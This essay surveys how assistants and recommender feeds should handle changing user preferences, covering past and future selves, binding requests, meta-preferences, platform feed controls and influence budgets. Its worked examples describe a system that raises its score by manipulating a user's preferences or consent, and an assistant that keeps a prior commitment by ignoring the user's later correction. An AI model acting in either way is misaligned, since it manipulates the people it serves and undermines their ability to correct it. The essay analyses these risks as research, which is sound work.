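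Future selves have a claim to some weight because they will live with the decision. The claim of past selves is less obvious. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent years practising music and studying so that she could play in a band. She has suddenly lost interest and wants to study physics, and her earlier work has helped her win a university place. He argues that she may reasonably give some weight to the selves who made those sacrifices. If Alice is healthier today because of weeks of dull dinners, her earlier, worried self has a similar claim.

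Parfit doubted that anyone can judge a whole life from outside time, because every judgment comes from a particular moment. Choosing the weights raises the same problem, since Alice would probably choose different ones when worried than when relaxed. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders her weights before each decision may never carry out a consistent plan.

Weighting can also bring back the assistant's incentive to influence Alice. Suppose it weights each Alice by the number of dinners at which she exists. If it says nothing, each Alice has a weight of 50%, and it can score at most 0 points. If it keeps her worried throughout, ten healthy dinners score 40. If it soothes her at the first dinner, relaxed Alice has a weight of 90%, and ten fast-food dinners score 62. Pettigrew's theory is about people's own choices, so it does not have to deal with an adviser who can decide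 which selves will exist.

In later work on nudges, Pettigrew does consider outside influence. As Carroll and colleagues describe his test, a person must approve of the nudge both before and after it. ParetoUD extends this idea to long series of actions but is stricter, because in Pettigrew's test each self judges by a weighted view that already takes her other selves into account.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks when AI companions should challenge a user's immediate wishes for the sake of her long-term well-being. An assistant with no explicit weights for the two will still favour one over the other. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes tests in which language models chose between sooner and later outcomes. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later outcomes when the prompt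 favoured the future, but they only partly adapted their choices to different kinds of people. Newer models have replaced both, but developers could use similar tests to check which outcomes an assistant favours.

### Requests that bind a later self

Alice's first request differs from an ordinary past preference because she made it to restrict her later choices. The economist Robert Strotz argued in 1955 that people who expect to abandon their plans can either commit themselves in advance or make only plans they will keep. Thomas Schelling, also an economist, studied how people recruit others to enforce rules they have set for themselves. An AI assistant could be good at enforcing such rules because it is always present and can keep refusing without getting tired.

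The case for keeping such a request is strongest when the later wish is a temptation. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants to call a priest. Many economists would say that temptation has temporarily changed Bill's preferences. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his old values but that fear keeps him from acting on them, which would explain why tempted people feel torn. Brenda, by contrast, converts after seeing a sculpture in the Vatican and is fatally injured on her way home. When she calls for a priest, she is acting on her new values.

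Refusing the fast food serves Alice's current values if she is like Bill, but holds her to values she no longer has if she is like Brenda. Her message to the assistant could be the same in both cases. Repeated requests on calm mornings would suggest a real change, while requests she makes only late at night and regrets the next day would suggest temptation.

Even a real change in preferences may not cancel the earlier request. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity after he retires. He knows that by then he will want to leave the money to his children. If he signs, it is to stop his future self from acting on values he expects to hold sincerely, so releasing him because his values had sincerely changed would defeat the agreement's purpose.

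Tests of assistants can include an unargued assumption about which preferences count. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether an assistant gives in to an immediate preference that conflicts with the user's long-term goal. One sign is that the assistant stops pushing for difficult but necessary actions. This is a useful check for flattery, but it assumes the stated goal is fixed, so an assistant could be marked down for accepting a real change of mind from Alice.

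Binding requests also conflict with the off switch. Carroll and colleagues point out that an assistant can credibly commit to a plan only if the person can't switch it off. To keep Alice's first request after she changes her mind, the assistant would have to ignore her correction. The conflict is mild while she can still phone the restaurant herself, but it would be much more serious if the assistant controlled her bank account.

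Alice could reduce the conflict by making her first request more precise. She might ask the assistant to wait a day before ordering fast food, or to refuse only until her doctor says she has recovered. A waiting period would prevent most orders prompted by late-night cravings without holding her to a diet she had truly given up. But she can only write exceptions for changes she foresees, so the assistant would still have to decide how to handle the rest.

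## Asking users which preferences and which changes they endorse

Ruth watches videos of celebrities arguing most nights and usually wishes the next morning that she had gone to bed instead. She enjoys the videos at the time, so her viewing history suggests that she wants more of them. Her wish to enjoy them less is a meta-preference, like Alice's wish to stick to her diet, but Ruth has never entered it into her feed.

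Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that feeds, by design, frustrate people's "second-order desires", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for desires about which desires to have. Brown's reason is that feeds rely mainly on behaviour, which doesn't reveal whether someone approves of what they watched.

Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set a limit and were still using one in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people evidently want to use their phones less than they do, but a time limit doesn't show which videos they would rather not have in their feed.

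### Guilty pleasures and other combinations

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that recommenders learn what users think of their own preferences. They distinguish four combinations:

| | Likes something | Dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves of this preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
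| **Disapproves of this preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Ruth enjoys celebrity videos but wishes she didn't, which makes them a guilty pleasure. Birdwatching is a righteous pleasure for her because she endorses enjoying it. A feed that ranks videos by viewing time treats both kinds of pleasure alike. Someone who dislikes exercise and wishes they didn't has a guilty hatred.

Disapproving of a preference is different from wanting to lose it. Ruth might feel silly about the celebrity videos and still be happy to keep watching them. Ashton and Franklin therefore treat wishes about one's future preferences separately. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on so many dishes. The table also leaves out how strong each preference is. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically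 override a strong ordinary preference, so a feed that removed every guilty pleasure would serve some users badly.

People also have preferences about how they change. Ruth might be glad if a documentary persuaded her to eat less meat, but object if her feed wore her down with repetition, even if she ended up with the same diet. Ashton and Franklin argue that earlier remedies, including the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives, don't account for such preferences. Those remedies are based on what caused a change, but some users welcome changes that a recommender caused. Asking Ruth about the owl film could reveal that she was glad of it.

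### Consent before a change

Ashton and Franklin mainly propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask for the user's consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about its likely effect on them. They also suggest that a recommender tell users what it has inferred about them. If it infers from someone's viewing that they love 1970s musicals, and they say they don't, it can treat those films as an anomaly.

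The proposal requires forecasts for individual users, which are hard to make. Tastes may also shift through hundreds of small exposures, none of which would justify a warning by itself. Asking about a subject once a month would be more practical than asking about every video.

A user may also refuse a change she would later have been glad of. If the feed had warned Ruth that a film about owls might lead her to spend her weekends in a marsh, she might well have declined. The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two contain the same information. A feed could truthfully describe the same change to Ruth as "a new hobby" or "more time looking at screens", and would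 probably get different answers.

Ashton and Franklin themselves raise a further objection, that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then obtain their consent. Suppose Ruth's feed earns 8 engagement points on a night with celebrity videos and 5 on a night without them. If it respects her wish to avoid them for 100 nights, it earns 500 points. If it instead spends the first ten nights on videos about the harm of feeling guilty, at 4 points a night, and Ruth then agrees to celebrity videos for the remaining 90, it earns 40 + 90 × 8 = 760.

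Researchers say nobody knows how easily a feed could change a user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Meta-preferences are usually more stable than other preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change both, and a feed has months to influence a user. Asking users what they think of their meta-preferences would not solve the problem, because the feed could change those opinions too. Designers could instead judge the feed against wishes the user recorded earlier, so that it gains nothing by changing them, but that would risk locking users into wishes they no longer hold.

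### Steering a feed by refusing what it offers

If a service never asks a user what she wants, she can still try to show it by refusing some of what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates when this is worthwhile. As in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model of an impulsive viewer, the user has a deliberate part that decides whether to start and an impulsive part that determines how long she continues.

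One of Shirali's examples is a music app that someone uses while working. Suppose Ruth wants calm music, which is worth 10 points to her and keeps her listening for 30 minutes. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs keep her listening for 60 minutes but are worth only 8 points while she works, because they distract her. The app is designed to maximize listening time. It assigns probabilities to whether a user is like Ruth or would rather hear the singer, and updates them each time the user accepts or refuses what it offers.

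If Ruth always accepts the singer, the app has no reason to play anything else. To make calm music the better choice for the app, she has to accept the singer less than half the time, because 60 minutes times her chance of accepting must be less than 30. In general, the condition is

chance of accepting the tempting item < time spent on the rewarding item / time spent on the tempting item

Suppose most other users want the singer, so the app starts with the singer's songs. Those users always accept these songs, so one refusal shows that Ruth is different, and the app plays calm music from then on. By refusing, she gives up 8 points now and gains 2 points on every later recommendation.

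Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight she gives to the future. Let each recommendation count γ (gamma) times as much as the one before it. Always accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) points, and refusing the singer is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) recommendations, which has to be longer than

value of the rewarding item / (value of the rewarding item − value of the tempting item) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

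If Ruth looks fewer than five recommendations ahead, she accepts the singer every time, and the app in effect steers her. Over 100 recommendations, she would get 800 points instead of 990. She has to look further ahead when the two options are closer in value, such as ten recommendations if the singer were worth 9 points to her.

A small costly signal makes steering easier. Suppose the app adds a "not for me" button that takes 1 point of effort to press. Users who want the singer have no reason to press it, so pressing it tells the app what kind of user Ruth is. She can then accept the singer just under half the time without being mistaken for a fan who wants nothing else. Her first recommendation is worth about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 points instead of 0, and the critical horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5:

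| Ruth's horizon, in recommendations | Always accept the singer | Always refuse the singer | Press the button and accept just under half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | **20** | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | **33** |
| 10 | 80 | 90 | **93** |

The button changes the outcome for a user with a horizon of four, who would otherwise give in. If the button were so hard to find that using it took 4 points of effort, pressing it would be no better than refusing.

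These thresholds apply only when other users' tastes count heavily against Ruth's. If enough users share her tastes and are willing to refuse the singer, the app starts with calm music and she needs no foresight.

Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the app knows how each kind of user behaves. The first assumption would fail for a shopper who is still learning what she wants. The model also assumes that Ruth's deliberate part makes every decision to start, which may not be true at midnight. But Shirali cites research by Cen and colleagues, which found that real users do adapt their behaviour to shape later recommendations. These users click partly to influence what they are shown, so a recommender that treats every click as a sign of enjoyment will misread them.

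### Buttons, sliders and written instructions

TikTok's "Not interested" button is one such signal. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (2026), co-written by Levi Kaplan and Piotr Sapiezynski, tested how well users can control the app's feed. According to Northeastern Global News (2026), the researchers used automated accounts to check complaints that users' rejections had no lasting effect.

Shopifreaks' *TikTok's 'not interested' feedback cuts unwanted videos 84% but only briefly* (2026) reports a test that used 90 automated accounts and videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting. Pressing the "not interested" button reduced unwanted videos by about 84%, compared with 48% for skipping them. But the videos gradually returned unless an account kept pressing the button, and watching one even briefly could undo the effect. The button was also hard to find. In Shirali's model, a single signal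 has a permanent effect, so real users have to do more than the model's users. Because automated accounts have no preferences, the test shows how the feed responds but not whether people are happier with the result.

An earlier audit of YouTube, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, collected data from 22,722 volunteers. It found that the site's controls had a small but measurable effect on unwanted recommendations. The audit dates from 2022, before platforms introduced most of the controls that let users describe in words what they want.

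Instagram launched Your Algorithm in December 2025 and had extended it across the app by June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) explains that users can read an AI-written summary of their supposed interests and correct it. Threads, a text-based app also owned by Meta, followed with Dear Algo, which Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes. YouTube is testing a separate feed that users describe in a prompt. TikTok has topic sliders, which eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* describes.

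| Control | What the user can do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Correct a list of interests and ask for more or less of a topic | At launch, no way to ask for fewer ads |
| Threads' Dear Algo | Ask in writing for more or less of something | The request is a public post and lasts three days |
| YouTube's custom feed | Describe the videos she wants | The prompt expires after 30 days without use |
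| TikTok's topic sliders | Turn categories such as dance or sports up or down | The slider for AI-generated videos does not remove them entirely |

Ruth could use some of these tools to express a meta-preference, for example by asking for fewer celebrity arguments even if she keeps watching them. But it is often unclear how much weight such a request has relative to later behaviour, as Trattner noted of Meta's chatbot instructions. YouTube warns that videos watched in the custom feed may influence a user's main recommendations. According to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*, users also have to keep their watch and search histories on, so they can't replace behavioural signals with instructions.

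A request that expires after three days suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, and it won't keep shaping her feed long after her interests change. It is much less useful for a lasting wish such as Ruth's, because she would have to repeat it publicly twice a week. Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a guide to TikTok, lists refreshing the feed as another option, but a full reset would discard Ruth's bird videos along with the celebrity ones.

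Some conversational assistants, including ChatGPT, let users inspect and delete what the assistant has stored about them. This helps with outdated facts, such as a past interest in kidney disease. But a user who likes fast food and wishes they didn't can't convey this by deleting "likes fast food" from the assistant's memory. Telling the assistant directly would let it know how to treat their next craving.

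There is little evidence about how many people use the newer controls. Instagram's announcements give no figures for use or satisfaction. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the feed adjusted surprisingly quickly, but this was one reporter's trial. Brown cites a 2022 review by Stray and colleagues, which found that many users see no value in controls. Brown replies that this finding concerns older tools, such as buttons for seeing fewer similar posts, and that people may be more willing to talk to a feed. None of the controls in the table asks users how they want their tastes to change.

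### A budget for influence

Buttons and prompts leave the work to users, while *Constructive Alignment* would put limits on the system itself. Its authors, Kanwal and Tran, divide a person's preferences into four layers:

- **Short-term wants:** Ruth wants to watch another celebrity video.
- **Practical goals:** she wants to be asleep by eleven so that she can work well the next day.
- **Identity:** she wants to be someone who keeps her promises to herself.
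- **Values:** she cares about health, security and her friends.

They would limit how much these layers conflict, measured by how differently each layer would guide Ruth's actions. Her late nights would count as a conflict between her wants and her goals. But a system could reduce that conflict by persuading her to stop caring about sleep. The limit therefore depends on another of their constraints, a budget on how far the system may change her preferences.

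The budget works by comparing two forecasts, one of Ruth's preferences with the system and one under a baseline. If *d*ₜ is the distance between the average preferences in the two forecasts at step *t*, the system has to satisfy

*d*₀ + *d*₁ + … + *d*_T ≤ *B* and *d*ₜ ≤ δ at every step

*B* is the total budget, and δ (delta) is the largest difference allowed at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a cap on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline at each moment.

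Suppose Ruth's interest in birdwatching is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 for ten weeks after the owl film, and the budget is 20:

| Baseline | Her interest under the baseline | Difference each week | Total over ten weeks | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recommends anything about birds | 0 | 5 | 50 | No |
| A friend suggests nature films | 4 | 1 | 10 | Yes |

The 2022 penalty uses random recommendations as its baseline, which could give yet another total. Ruth is equally pleased with her new hobby in each case, but the calculation doesn't include her approval.

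The sum also keeps growing as long as a change lasts. Even with the friend as the baseline, Ruth's hobby would exceed the budget after 20 weeks, although the feed had done nothing more to encourage it. A system close to its limit would have an incentive to lead her away from birds. Comparing averages can instead miss changes. If a feed were equally likely to move someone's political views five points left or right, the average would stay the same and the feed would use none of its budget.

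Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget and the measure of distance open, and say that each choice involves a value judgment. They call their constraints "meta-preferences", but these are limits that designers impose, not wishes that users have expressed. A company that sets the budget has a commercial reason to make it generous. A regulator would be more independent but could hardly know that Ruth welcomes new hobbies and would object to any influence on her politics. Ruth knows this, but a feed could influence her choice of budget, just as it could influence her consent. As a compromise, regulators could set a maximum, users could choose stricter limits on particular subjects, and outside auditors could check the forecasts.

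The framework helps to separate responsibility for different kinds of influence by distinguishing what the algorithm recommends from how the company presents it, for example through autoplay or the wording of a question. Kanwal and Tran also argue that requirements should increase with a system's influence, so a service that someone uses once a year would need fewer safeguards than a feed she opens every day. They have not tested the framework, and a working version would need forecasts of all four layers for each user.

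### Can satisfying preferences justify a recommender?

Limiting a system's influence on users doesn't settle whether giving people what they prefer is a good aim. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise the usual case for recommenders, which is that they make users better off by estimating and satisfying their preferences. They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences has contradicted. For example, Ruth chooses to watch videos late at night, but that doesn't establish that she endorses the choice or that it is good for her.

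A defender could reply that recommenders need only be better than the alternatives. Few people would swap a personalised feed for a random one, and users in Kalra's experiment spent less time on the platform when it showed them random posts. But that could be because the random feed was less useful to them or because it was less compulsive.

Brown describes a simplified ranking formula that adds points for likely comments and shares but subtracts them for probable clickbait and low-quality news. Companies can also cite such deductions to show that their feeds do not simply maximise engagement. The deductions may well help users, but they reflect the company's view of quality, so they would not reduce the number of celebrity videos Ruth sees unless the company also thought those videos were bad.

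Learning meta-preferences is a better answer to Brown's complaint, because a feed that had learned Ruth's wishes could stop working against them. It is only a partial answer to Khosrowi and Beck, because people can endorse preferences that are bad for them, such as a dangerous diet. Philosophers have tried to close this gap with theories of informed preference, but those theories have their own problems. Khosrowi and Beck call for research across several disciplines to work out which preferences matter for welfare, and they do not conclude that recommenders are unjustifiable.

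Brown also argues that recommenders can help people understand themselves. For example, the BBC journalist Ellie House began to question her sexuality after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes, and she concluded for herself that she was bisexual.

The same process can mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed shows her a lot of conservative religious content. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her relatives, but the feed was responding to her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what "users like you" means, including whether those users are similar in what they watch or where they live. Such explanations are hard to extract from the most complex systems.

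Giving users more control could also prevent useful discoveries. If House had chosen every topic in advance, she would probably not have asked for the playlists that made her think. Brown suggests that a feed could show users which groups have similar tastes to theirs and ask whether they want to see more of what those groups like. After the owl film, Ruth's feed might show her that many people who finished it later took up birdwatching, and ask whether she wants to see more about it. She could accept even if she hadn't wanted the hobby before, but the feed would still have chosen which hobby to ask her about.
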